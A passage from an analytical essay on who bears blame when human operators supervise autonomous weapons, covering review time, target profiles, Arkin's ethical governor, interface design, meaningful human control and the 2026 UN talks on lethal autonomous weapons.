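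Consent is roughly Sharkey's level 3, which he rejects outright. He relies on an experiment by Cummings that tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators using that level became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. Both findings can be true, because approving suggestions can raise accuracy overall while lowering it when the software is wrong. How serious that loss of accuracy is depends on how often the software is wrong and how much harm a mistake does.

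### Time for each decision

The second illustration concerns review time. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer spends 20 minutes on each target and catches 70% of the errors, while another spends 20 seconds and catches 5%. The catch rates are invented, and for simplicity neither reviewer rejects a correct target.

| Time per target | Wrong targets that get through | Share of approved targets that are wrong | Total time |
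|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30 | 3.2% | 333 hours |
| 20 seconds | 95 | 9.5% | 5.6 hours |

The slow review takes about 328 hours longer and prevents 65 wrongful attacks, or roughly five extra hours of work per attack prevented. An army could hardly claim that this was unreasonable to require, unless the delay led to deaths elsewhere.

The quick review achieves very little, since 10% of the targets were wrong before anyone looked. It also does little to justify an attack. Suppose killing an innocent person is *w* times as bad as sparing a combatant. After a quick review, striking an approved target does less expected harm than sparing it only if *w* is below about 9.5. After a slow review, *w* can be as high as 30. A commander who thinks *w* is 20 may therefore act on the slow review but not on the quick one.

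A reviewer limited to 20 seconds has a good excuse for missing any particular error. But if she knows that she catches only one error in twenty, she knows her approval does almost nothing to rule out an error, and she should tell somebody. The officer who set the limit has no such excuse unless he had good reason to think that 20 seconds was enough. He could easily test this by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

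More time helps only if the operator can use it to learn something, which Holbrook's participants could not.

### Targets and weapons per operator

Giving each operator more weapons can also leave less time for each decision. According to an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, a soldier who supervises five drones and approves each strike is clearly in control, but with 50 or 100 his role is more symbolic than real. Even five may be too many. In the first illustration, the operator could check only three of five in a minute, and Rebensky and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to manage three or more vehicles. But the number of decisions that arrive together matters more than the number of drones, so if only one of the five finds a target at a time, the operator may have all the time she needs.

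Ukraine has strong reasons to give each operator more to do. According to The Cipher Brief, one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and front-line units are at 50 to 60% of their intended strength. Ukraine's Avengers software, which analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, but people still check the targets and decide which to attack.

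Spending 20 minutes on each of 12,000 items would take 4,000 hours, which is a 40-hour week for 100 people. At 20 seconds each, two people could do it in a week. Ukraine presumably doesn't need to check every item so thoroughly, since many will be duplicates or not worth a missile. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts will "rubber-stamp" what the software proposes, but it gives no figures on how long they take or how many recommendations they reject. Its evidence concerns the volume of work, so rubber-stamping in Ukraine remains a plausible guess.

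A commander who is short of soldiers may be justified in taking risks that would be reckless in a better-staffed army, but this does not make the operator responsible for those risks. If she did what one person could with 50 drones, the commander has to show that using all 50 was better than keeping some on the ground.

### Limits set before launch

A weapon that attacks without approval needs a target profile, the set of conditions under which it will apply force. People can also limit where it may attack and for how long. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, proposes rules about these profiles to preserve human control, because operators also rely on them to understand what the weapon can do.

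Such limits give the operator less to decide during the attack and more to decide beforehand. Suppose civilian vehicles that the software could mistake for tanks enter an area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one enters is about 5% in half an hour and about 63% in ten hours. The commander whose weapon killed the farmer in his harvester had good evidence that the area was empty. She would have had much less of an excuse if she had left the weapon there until the next morning, because her evidence would have been old by then.

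A tight limit on the weapon's use protects people less if nobody knows how often the vehicles it would target turn up. An operator also learns little from a target profile she can't inspect. If the profile lists "armoured vehicles" and the software classifies school buses with metal shutters as armoured, the people who wrote and tested the profile are mainly to blame.

People may feel less responsible for setting a weapon's limits than for firing a shot. *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates* (Bhattacharyya and Carroll, 2022) summarises an experiment on medical triage in which van der Waa and colleagues varied how much an artificial agent decided. People had meaningful control and felt responsible when the outcomes appeared quickly, but both the control and the feeling seemed to weaken when the outcomes took longer. An operator who enters an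 area for the weapon at noon and learns in the evening what it attacked faces a similar delay. She is no less responsible for the area she chose, but she may need to be reminded of that responsibility before launch.

### Arkin's governor and adviser

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the most detailed attempt to build such reminders. His design includes software that can block a weapon from firing (the "ethical governor") and an interface that shows people the responsibility they are accepting (the "responsibility adviser").

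*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes two kinds of rule for the governor. Prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war, forbid certain attacks, such as those on religious sites. Obligations, drawn from the orders for a mission, require the weapon to attack particular targets in particular places. The governor lets the weapon fire only if an obligation applies and no prohibition does, so it blocks any attack that is permitted but not required.

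Before a mission, the adviser takes the operator through five steps:

1. She enters her name, military ID number and the date of her last training, and the system checks that she may run the mission.
2. She picks a mission that a commander has approved.
3. She reads each obligation in plain language, with related cases from the news, and accepts them one by one.
4. She does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since her training.
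5. She types her name to accept responsibility.

During the mission she can reverse the governor's decision in either direction.

| Governor | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids firing | Does not override | The weapon cannot fire |
| Forbids firing | Overrides | The weapon can fire |
| Permits firing | Does not override | The weapon can fire |
| Permits firing | Overrides | The weapon cannot fire |

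Arkin and his colleagues make it much easier to stop an attack than to force one. One person can stop the weapon immediately, without reading anything first. To make it fire against the governor's ruling, two people must each enter a code, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, after reading which rules they would break. Arkin and his colleagues think it might be wiser to allow overrides only to prevent firing.

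This design affects blame mainly by giving the operator knowledge. Two officers who read that the target is beside a hospital, tick the box and fire cannot say they did not know. But an operator can also click through ten obligations and type her name without reading any of them, in which case her acceptance is recorded but she has learned nothing. Arkin and his colleagues believe that making responsibility explicit can solve Sparrow's problem, though they admit it would be naive to expect the adviser to settle every issue. As with the moral gambit, typing her name does not make an operator to blame for a mistake she could not have foreseen.

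The governor might also make operators less careful. If it permits an attack, an operator may assume that somebody has already done the moral thinking, though the software has only compared sensor data with a list. For example, it can protect a cemetery only if the cemetery is on its map.

Arkin and colleagues tested very little of this on people. In their feasibility check, an experimenter played a new user in two scenarios. In one, based on a real event, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the software adviser correctly displayed both the obligation to attack such fighters and the prohibition on attacking them there. The researchers still planned to test whether such advice leads people to obey the laws of war more often.

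### Stopping the weapon and losing the link

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Arkin compared the power to stop the weapon to "a big red button" that says "don't shoot". If an operator has such a button, sees a weapon heading for a bus and has time to press it, she is responsible for whether she does. The button adds little to her responsibility if she cannot see the bus.

The operator's stop button also depends on a working link. Suppose the operator would notice 70% of the weapon's mistakes in time to stop them, but the enemy jams the link 40% of the time. She can then stop only 42% of the mistakes (0.7 × 0.6). She could stop even fewer in practice, since enemies have most reason to jam the link where the fighting is heaviest.

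Designers have to decide what the weapon does when its link to the operator fails. If it holds fire, the enemy can disable it with a jammer. If it carries on, a supervised weapon becomes an autonomous one. The problem is smaller for a weapon that needs the operator's approval to fire, because it has no permission to fire if the link fails before approval arrives.

An operator who launches a weapon that carries on after losing contact should decide as though she might never be able to stop it. If jamming is common in the area, she cannot later excuse herself by saying that she meant to watch the attack. If her unit told her that the weapon returns home when it loses contact, and it doesn't, whoever misinformed her is to blame. Arkin's design does not deal with loss of contact, and people who recommend an abort button often don't say what should happen when the button stops working.

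### What the operator sees

Sharkey imagines an operator who sees a man firing a rifle and takes him for an enemy. A quick look around would have shown that the man was shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. The operator has some excuse if her screen showed only a close-up of the man, but much less if she could have zoomed out and did not.

Showing operators more information tends to make them more responsible. This is reasonable if they can use the information in the time they have. If they were also held responsible for information they had no time to use, a manufacturer could protect itself by putting every possible warning in a corner of the screen and pointing out after each accident that the operator had the facts.

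The *Vincennes* shows how a display can make true information hard to use. Cummings attributes the crew's belief that the airliner was descending largely to the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. Controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and subtract them in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. A sailor who got the subtraction wrong in the middle of a battle is much less to blame than one who ignored an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing.

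Software could also show its reasons or how confident it is. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students decided 200 times which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a search, with advice from a recommender. Everyone used both a more and a less transparent display, and about half also saw how confident the recommender was. Greater transparency improved how accurately people used the advice, but confidence information did not. This is a warning for anyone who hopes that a score of 87% will tell an operator when to be careful, and Rebensky and colleagues had suggested confidence ratings as a remedy for complacency. But choosing a search vehicle is a long way from choosing whom to kill, and a different way of showing confidence might work better. (Detailed information also removed the Israeli soldiers' preference for human analysts.)

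### Moral buffers

Cummings worries that an interface may also change how operators feel about what they are doing. She uses the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that an interface puts between people and the consequences of their actions.

Cummings's main example is a military planning tool that uses a happy cartoon dog as its help feature, even though its users are planning attacks that will kill people. She accepts that a cheerful picture might make a stressful job easier, but thinks making the work feel like a game is the wrong way to do that.

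She expects buffers to matter because they put physical distance between people and their victims, and because people treat computers as though the computers were in charge. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, people believed they were giving someone else increasingly strong electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused to continue when they could see the victim, but only 35% when he was out of sight. Her example for computers is APACHE, a hospital program that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it for consultation only, but a doctor who has seen it make many accurate predictions might come to feel that the computer had turned off the life support.

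Milgram's results are good evidence that distance can weaken resistance to hurting someone, though drone crews can often see their targets on video. The results don't show whether a picture of a dog in attack-planning software has a similar effect. Cummings claims only that such a graphic could help to create a moral buffer. She reports no experiment in which people planned attacks with and without one, though it would be easy to run.

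Even if the dog makes planners feel detached, that feeling gives them no better excuse for overlooking a school. The designers who included the dog may also be partly to blame if they had reason to think it would make people careless, just as someone who distracts a driver is partly to blame for a crash even though the distraction doesn't excuse the driver. The display on the *Vincennes* did give the crew a better excuse, because it made the facts harder to find.

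### Judging before the machine does

Usually the software proposes a decision and the operator checks it. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the operator should decide first and the AI should then check her decision.

In one thought experiment, a terrorist's drone is carrying a bomb towards a full stadium. Defenders can bring it down with nets, but it will probably explode where it lands. In the usual arrangement, the AI chooses a park as the crash site because few people are there. The supervisor is in a hurry and lets the choice stand. A kindergarten is holding its garden party in the park, and many children die. People blame the supervisor, although he could hardly have known better than the AI. In the reversed arrangement, the AI shows possible crash sites without recommending one. The operator looks at who is in the park and picks another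 site, where more people are likely to die. The AI then recommends the park instead, and she makes the final choice.

Christen and colleagues think it is clearer who is responsible when the operator decides before the AI does, and they are probably right. But in their story the second operator checks who is in the park and the first does not, and that matters more than the order of the decisions. A supervisor with time to check could have vetoed the choice of the park. An operator who decides first may also give way when the AI's judgment differs from hers. Holbrook's participants gave their own judgment before they heard the robot's, and most still changed their minds when the two differed. Judging first does guarantee evidence of what the operator thought before the machine influenced her.

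To support the proposal, Christen and colleagues cite an experiment that some of them ran with others. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, had 119 students play 30 rounds of a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The students then watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landings by a human or an AI and guessed whether each would succeed. These are the results when they knew which was flying:

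| | AI flying | Human flying |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, landings that succeeded | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Correct guesses, landings that failed | 54.2% | 65.9% |

The students found the AI harder to predict than human pilots, even when they did not know which was flying, apparently because the AI flew differently. Human pilots tried to steady the craft above the flags and then descend, while the AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide in along the ground. The students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. This should worry anyone who relies on supervisors, because supervisors who don't know they are missing errors have no reason to ask for help.

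Poor prediction matters even more when failures are rare. Suppose a weapon is wrong in 50 of 1,000 engagements, and a supervisor predicts its failures and successes as well as these students did. She would stop about 27 of the 50 wrong engagements and about 365 of the 950 right ones, so only 7% of her interventions would be justified. Her commander would soon tell her to intervene less. Real supervisors have training and a different task, so these figures are only an illustration.

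The experiment is a good argument against relying on people to catch an AI's failures, but it is weak support for having an AI catch human errors, which it did not test. Christen and colleagues accept that an AI would have to do this at least as well as people do, and without adding to the operator's stress. They also leave open when a person may override the AI's veto. In another experiment they describe, people held an AI expert less morally responsible than a human one but trusted it more, so an operator may find an AI's objections hard to resist.

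The safest design would let the AI delay or block an attack but never propose one. People could still die if the AI mistakenly stopped a necessary defence, but it could not prompt anyone to kill. A person would start every attack and would be the obvious one to question about it.

### A second approver

A second approver helps only if she works independently, as with the three checkers in the earlier example. In the illustration with 1,000 targets, a second 20-minute reviewer who works independently and also catches 70% would reduce the wrong targets from 30 to 9. A second 20-second reviewer would reduce them only from 95 to about 90, and perhaps by less, because she would probably miss the same errors the first reviewer couldn't see in 20 seconds.

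Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision. People tend to put in less effort in groups than alone, an effect called social loafing, and she suspects that operators may treat the computer as another member of the group. Arkin, by contrast, requires a second person to agree before anyone can override the governor. The two recommendations can be reconciled, because Cummings's worry applies to a routine second signature on every target, whereas Arkin's second person joins only for a rare and drastic step and sees the violated rules on the screen.

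If Miller is right that responsibility is not a fixed total, requiring two people to approve an attack does not halve either person's blame. But the first approver can no longer claim that she had nobody to consult, and the second is responsible for whatever checking she agreed to do. An army that wants the benefit of a second approver should have her decide before she sees the first approver's answer. Neither Cummings nor Arkin reports a test of second approvers in targeting.

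### A record of who decided what

A record made during an attack affects whether anyone can find out if the operator is to blame, but not whether she is, because it does not change what she could see or do. In *Хто відповідає, коли автономний дрон помиляється?*, a column for a Ukrainian news site, Aviv Bar Zohar argues that investigators must be able to establish the last meaningful human decision, what the weapon was permitted to do and what it then did. LEGIT, a framework he developed as a doctoral researcher at Reichman University in Israel, includes such records along with legal review, clear duties, human involvement and training. He describes it as a research proposal, not an established standard.

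An operator may also be more careful if she knows she will have to explain her decisions. Cummings reports an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which some people had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights. They followed fewer wrong recommendations, missed fewer problems that the automation had not flagged, and performed better overall. This evidence is better than the evidence for most of these safeguards, though it concerns flying. It also suggests that the effect comes from expecting to give reasons, which an operator would not have to do if her actions were only logged. In Arkin's design, when someone overrides the governor in order to fire, the system automatically sends a message to military lawyers and international authorities, partly so that officers will think twice.

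A record can also be unfair to the operator. If it holds only her name, the target and the time of her approval, it makes her look solely responsible for the killing. To judge her properly, investigators would also need to know what was on her screen, how long she had to decide, how many other targets were waiting, whether the software had made its recommendation before she answered, whether the link was working, and which officer set the time limit and on what date.

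## What do meaningful human control and the current rules ask of the operator?

Investigators with a complete record of an attack would still need a standard to judge it by. For more than a decade, the most popular candidate has been "meaningful human control" over weapons. Most governments in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons agree that human control matters but disagree about what it requires. Both the American rules and the latest United Nations text use other terms for it.

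### From a slogan to two conditions

Article 36, the campaign group behind the proposed rules on target profiles, began publishing papers in 2013 that called for a legal requirement of meaningful human control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, explain why the phrase caught on. People can understand it without knowing how the software works, and it is vague enough for governments that disagree with each other to support it. It also lets them discuss how much control people should have over any weapon instead of arguing about which weapons count as autonomous.

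The same vagueness makes the phrase hard to apply. In 2019 the states in the talks endorsed the principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, and Amoroso and Tamburrini think the states agree on nothing beyond that. An operator cannot use that principle to work out whether 20 seconds is long enough to check a target.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning by setting two conditions. "Tracking" means the system responds to the relevant human reasons. "Tracing" means what the system does leads back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral role. They adapted these conditions from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, but apply them to people, software and hardware together rather than to one person's mind.

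We can therefore test for tracking much as we tested the operator's own responsiveness to reasons, by asking whether the attack would have stopped if the van had been a school bus. The test is met if either the software or the operator would have recognised the bus and the missile would not have been launched.

It is less clear whose reasons count. If the Russian operators in Zaporizhzhia wanted to burn down a petrol station, a drone that found the propane tanks tracked their reasons fairly well. So "relevant" reasons must include moral ones, such as the presence of civilians. But then a sniper who murders a civilian with an accurate rifle seems to fail the condition, although he has full control. The best solution is probably to treat tracking as a capacity. The system must be able to respond to reasons against an attack if the people using it care about those reasons. The sniper's rifle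 meets this condition, so he still counts as having full control when he commits the murder.

### Three weapons

| Weapon | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Tele-operated drone | Responds to whatever the crew can see and interpret correctly | Usually leads to the operator and the commander |
| Supervised air-defence battery | Responds to what its sensors and software can distinguish, and to other facts only if the operator notices them in time | Leads to the commander who chose automatic mode, and to the operator if she knows how the battery goes wrong |
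| Autonomous weapon with nobody watching | Responds only to reasons that people anticipated when they set its targets, area and period | Leads to the commander who launched it, if she knows how it behaves in such a place |

A tele-operated drone does best on both conditions, but it can still fail. In Kabul the crew could have held fire when a child appeared on the video, but nobody noticed the child. A person at the controls makes tracking possible, but tracking also requires someone to notice the reason to hold fire.

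Both conditions were in doubt when the Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado. The battery did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was friendly, and the crew had too little training to understand the system they were supervising. If a senior officer understood the system and still chose to use it, the shootdown traces back to that officer.

In the case of the farmer in the combine harvester, the tracing condition is met, because the commander knew how the weapon worked and knew that she was responsible for launching it. But once the weapon had misclassified the harvester as a tank, nothing in the system could respond to the farmer's presence. The weapon was then outside meaningful human control, even though the commander had done nothing blameworthy. A failure of control is a reason to change the weapon or restrict its use, whether or not anyone deserves blame for it.

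Tracing requires only one person to meet its conditions, and that person need not be the operator. An army could satisfy it with a well-informed general and an operator who knows almost nothing about the software. That would be better than an army in which an engineer understands the software, a commander understands the mission and nobody understands both. But the operator might still have no real control, and she would be the first to get public attention. To protect her from becoming a moral crumple zone, we would have to add a third requirement, that anyone the army presents as being in control must meet the conditions herself.

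### Should the required control vary?

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that people must keep three roles in any use of a weapon. Somebody must be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack (the "fail-safe actor"). Somebody must be in a position to answer for what happens (the "accountability attractor"). And a human moral agent must take part in decisions about people's lives (the "moral agency enactor"). This third role rests on an argument about dignity, and the next section discusses it.

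They argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS shoot down incoming objects, and nobody in the diplomatic talks has seriously objected to their doing so automatically. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the radar-hunting Harpy, can circle for up to nine hours, during which civilians may wander into the area. Yet the Pentagon's definition counts all three as autonomous weapons. A single rule for them would either be so strict that it made Iron Dome useless against rockets or be too loose for the Harpy.

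Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of human control over selecting and attacking targets by default. States could agree internationally on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, but only where less control would still leave people in all three roles. They argue that the default should be strict because it is hard to predict what these weapons will do in a messy environment, so a government that wants less control has to make the case for it.

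Under this scheme, a tele-operated drone meets the default as long as its crew really deliberate. A battery that intercepts missiles could qualify for an exception, but an autonomous weapon that hunts vehicles in a town almost certainly could not. How a weapon is used matters as much as its type. A Patriot battery might deserve an exception when only enemy missiles are in the air and lose it when many friendly aircraft are flying. The operator would then have the new job of noticing when the conditions for the exception no longer held.

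The proposal has a political weakness. Many states already own weapons that would break the default rule until exceptions for them were in place. A government with a system like Iron Dome would be foolish to accept the rule before negotiating its exception. In practice, states would have to agree on the default and a list of exceptions together, which is much harder than agreeing on either alone.

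### Can anyone have this much control?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that operators cannot exercise meaningful human control in practice because they tend to go along with the machine, know too little about how it works or what is happening around the target, and have too little time. If Schwarz is right, a rule that requires human control holds operators to a standard they cannot meet.

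The Patriot crew had all of these problems at once. But the limits vary with the job. The West Point cadets who could check an AI's advice, for example, seldom followed it when it was wrong. Schwarz's argument applies most strongly to supervisors who must veto a fast weapon, and less strongly to an analyst who has two hours and a telephone.

It also concerns control at the moment of attack, but a 2026 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology* argues that control exercised beforehand can be enough, even with no one in the loop. Suppose a commander has watched a stretch of sea all day and seen only two enemy warships there. She sends a weapon that nobody can call back, but it attacks only large steel hulls and shuts down after 20 minutes. She seems to have more control over who dies than an operator who has ten seconds to veto a strike on a crowded street.

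The operator has control only while her information about the area is still accurate. If a ferry could reach the area in 15 minutes, a 20-minute limit is too long, and she should shorten it or keep a way of recalling the weapon. In a city, where a bus may turn the corner, the safe period may be so short that she might as well steer the weapon herself. Control exercised beforehand can therefore be enough, but mostly in places that armies rarely fight over.

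Other critics think control is the wrong goal. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "meaningful human control" assumes rather simple machines and a person who micromanages them. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", based on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the outcome she wants and how much risk she will accept, and trusts her subordinates to work out how to achieve that outcome. Hepworth and colleagues expect people to move from controlling machines to commanding them in this way as the machines become more capable.

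That is unfair to most defenders of human control. Neither the tracking condition nor Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal requires anyone to steer a weapon from moment to moment. Mission command also depends on things that a machine may lack. The Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use describes initiative as a *duty* of subordinates, and says that trust depends on their competence at the task. A lieutenant who carries out her orders stupidly or cruelly has failed in her duty, and we can blame her as well as the commander. If Miller is right that software cannot recognise a moral reason, it has no such duty. Hepworth and colleagues themselves mark several principles of mission command as "Yes and No" for machines.

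Under this proposal, the operator would have a more senior role but not necessarily more control. Someone who used to choose targets for one drone would now state an intention to twenty. Under Australian doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, so the operator would presumably take on all three. Before she does, she ought to ask how the drones will act on her intention.

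She should ask because, according to another argument made in 2026, agentic AI takes over interpretation as well as execution. Agentic AI is software that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out its own steps. With the Harpy, people decided what counts as a hostile radar. But if a commander tells an agentic system to stop supplies from reaching the front, the system has to decide what counts as a supply. It might include ammunition lorries, bread vans, or the mechanic who repairs the vans.

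This is a serious problem for control beforehand. The commander at sea knew which kind of object she had authorised the weapon to attack, but this commander does not, because the system determined it after she gave the order. She would regain much of that control if the system had to show her a list of what it proposed to treat as supplies, wait for her to remove items such as bread vans, and get her approval for any later additions. This would be slower, and the approved list would be much like the target profiles that armies already use.

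### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's rules, set out in Directive 3000.09 in 2012, require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept the phrase when it updated the directive in 2023. Hepworth and colleagues still quoted the update's definition of an autonomous weapon in 2026.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who sends a weapon to a particular area for an hour, against a particular kind of target, may therefore have exercised an appropriate level of judgment even if nobody watches what happens next.

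The word "appropriate" is flexible, which suits a department with systems as different as missile interceptors and reconnaissance drones. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want the required control to vary, but they would let states relax it only by international agreement. Under the directive, American officials decide for themselves. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt.

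An operator with ten seconds to veto an attack could not easily show that her superiors had violated the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels". She would have a stronger case under its more specific requirements. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its users intended must stop or prompt the operator for more input. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact must not choose targets that no authorised operator has selected.

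These requirements improve the operator's position because she can test whether they are met. A display that makes sailors do subtraction, like the one on the *Vincennes*, would be hard to defend as readily understandable. The operator must also use the weapon with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. But the directive puts most of the specific demands on the people who build, test and approve the weapon, which seems right because she can't redesign her screen during an attack.

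### The British position

For years the British defence ministry counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher level intent and direction". As Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, no existing or foreseeable weapon can do that. Under this definition, Britain could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it might build. A House of Lords committee complained that the definition differed from everybody else's.

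In 2022 the ministry adopted a more useful formula, saying that it opposed weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle. Involvement is a weaker requirement than control, and because it applies throughout the lifecycle, human involvement in design and testing counts as well as the decision to fire. Officials have reportedly considered going further and dropping the rule that humans choose targets.

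Dropping that rule would change the operator's job but not the law of war, which would still bind British commanders. An operator who now picks out a particular vehicle might instead approve a kind of vehicle and an area, and she would need to know far more about the software's mistakes to do that responsibly. British diplomats have already allowed for such a change. In September 2026, according to the speech-recognition transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), they told other delegations that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that keeps attacks lawful. They considered human judgment critical, with armed forces putting it into effect through limits on the weapon and on how people use it.

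### What the United Nations experts agreed

The United Nations talks have also moved away from the word "meaningful". By 2025 the draft text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records one question this raised, which was whether using "context-appropriate" concedes that people may exercise their judgment indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Campaigners noticed the change, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

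GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood that December, was fairly specific about what such judgment and control involved:

- A human had to assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible had to be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting its targets, area, running time and number of engagements.
- The weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
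- People had to be able to deactivate it in time, or it had to be able to disable or destroy itself.

The draft also listed things that states should give their operators, including interfaces they can understand, instructions on using the weapon, and training in what its autonomous functions can and cannot do. States were to reduce automation bias as far as possible. States, parties to a conflict and individuals would remain responsible for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

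In the last week of the talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the delegations argued about the chair's proposal to change "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". In the original wording, "human" most naturally describes both judgment and control, but in the new wording it describes only judgment, so the control might come from a timer or a geographical limit in the software. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep wording in which "human" applies to both.

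Israel welcomed the new order. Its delegate said that the old one suggested someone continuously controlling the weapon, whereas humans can also exercise judgment when they design it, plan the mission and activate it. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. It said that threats in air defence arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully.

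Singapore is probably right about any one missile. The capacity can still be useful, because an operator who sees the battery fire at an airliner may be able to shut it down before it fires at a second one.

Panama wanted to keep human control partly so that courts could establish who is legally responsible when a weapon's use breaks the law. Bangladesh warned that control exercised "indirectly" might become merely remote or procedural, and that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. Canada wanted humans to decide which kind of control each situation needs, and did not regard the measures as obligations that all apply at once. It thought humans might apply that control before or during an attack.

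The ICRC took a position between these. It said that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It wanted all the listed measures to be compulsory, though their details could vary, and it wanted autonomous weapons limited to targets that are military by nature, such as a tank but not a bus carrying soldiers. This limit on targets would help operators a great deal, because they would not have to predict, hours ahead, how a civilian object will be used when the weapon finds it.

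This is the most sensible of these positions. The operator of an air-defence battery could meet its demands, but the phrase "the circumstances of a specific attack" still rules out launching a weapon into a district that nobody knows anything about.

The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, although it is officially dated the 4th. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, presenting the report a few days later. He kept the new word order when he described its requirement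 of control and human judgment, its account of how people exercise them, and its measures to support them. The report also requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, and it includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In den Bosch had already removed a paragraph about manufacturing and other matters. He told delegates that some would not accept the word "shall", which belongs in treaties, and that "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

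These cuts hurt operators more than it may seem, because their blame often depends on choices that designers made. A state may still make its weapons predictable and traceable, but if it doesn't, the operator has no provision in the text to cite.

Some states also made clear that they thought the text committed them to little. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye's delegate said it joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Türkiye read the word "must" as referring only to obligations that each state already has. It was entitled to do so, since the report is not binding. But an operator who wants to know what the report adds to her existing duties would get a different answer from the Turkish government than from the Austrian one.

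### Two more years

The experts' report went to a review conference of the treaty's member states, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted it to give negotiators one year to agree on a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the treaty's 128 members, or about 55%. But the members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

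Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would not settle what ten years of it had left open, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. By the time of the conference, about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

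Russia had given its reasons in September. It said that existing law already covers these weapons fully, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce the harm that war does. It accepted that human control is important for obeying the law but wanted each state to choose its form. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for Russian and American resistance: both countries are developing such weapons and want fewer restrictions.

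Existing law applies, as the report itself states, but the September debate is good evidence that this settles little. Governments that all accept the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution could not agree on whether people must be able to act on their judgment after launch, or whether limits on area and time are compulsory. If each state chooses its own form of control, an operator's protection against being given an impossible job depends on which army she serves in.

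The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing Swiss radio and television, that the members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts have two years to draft it and will also recommend what legal force it should have. According to Anews, a binding protocol remains possible.

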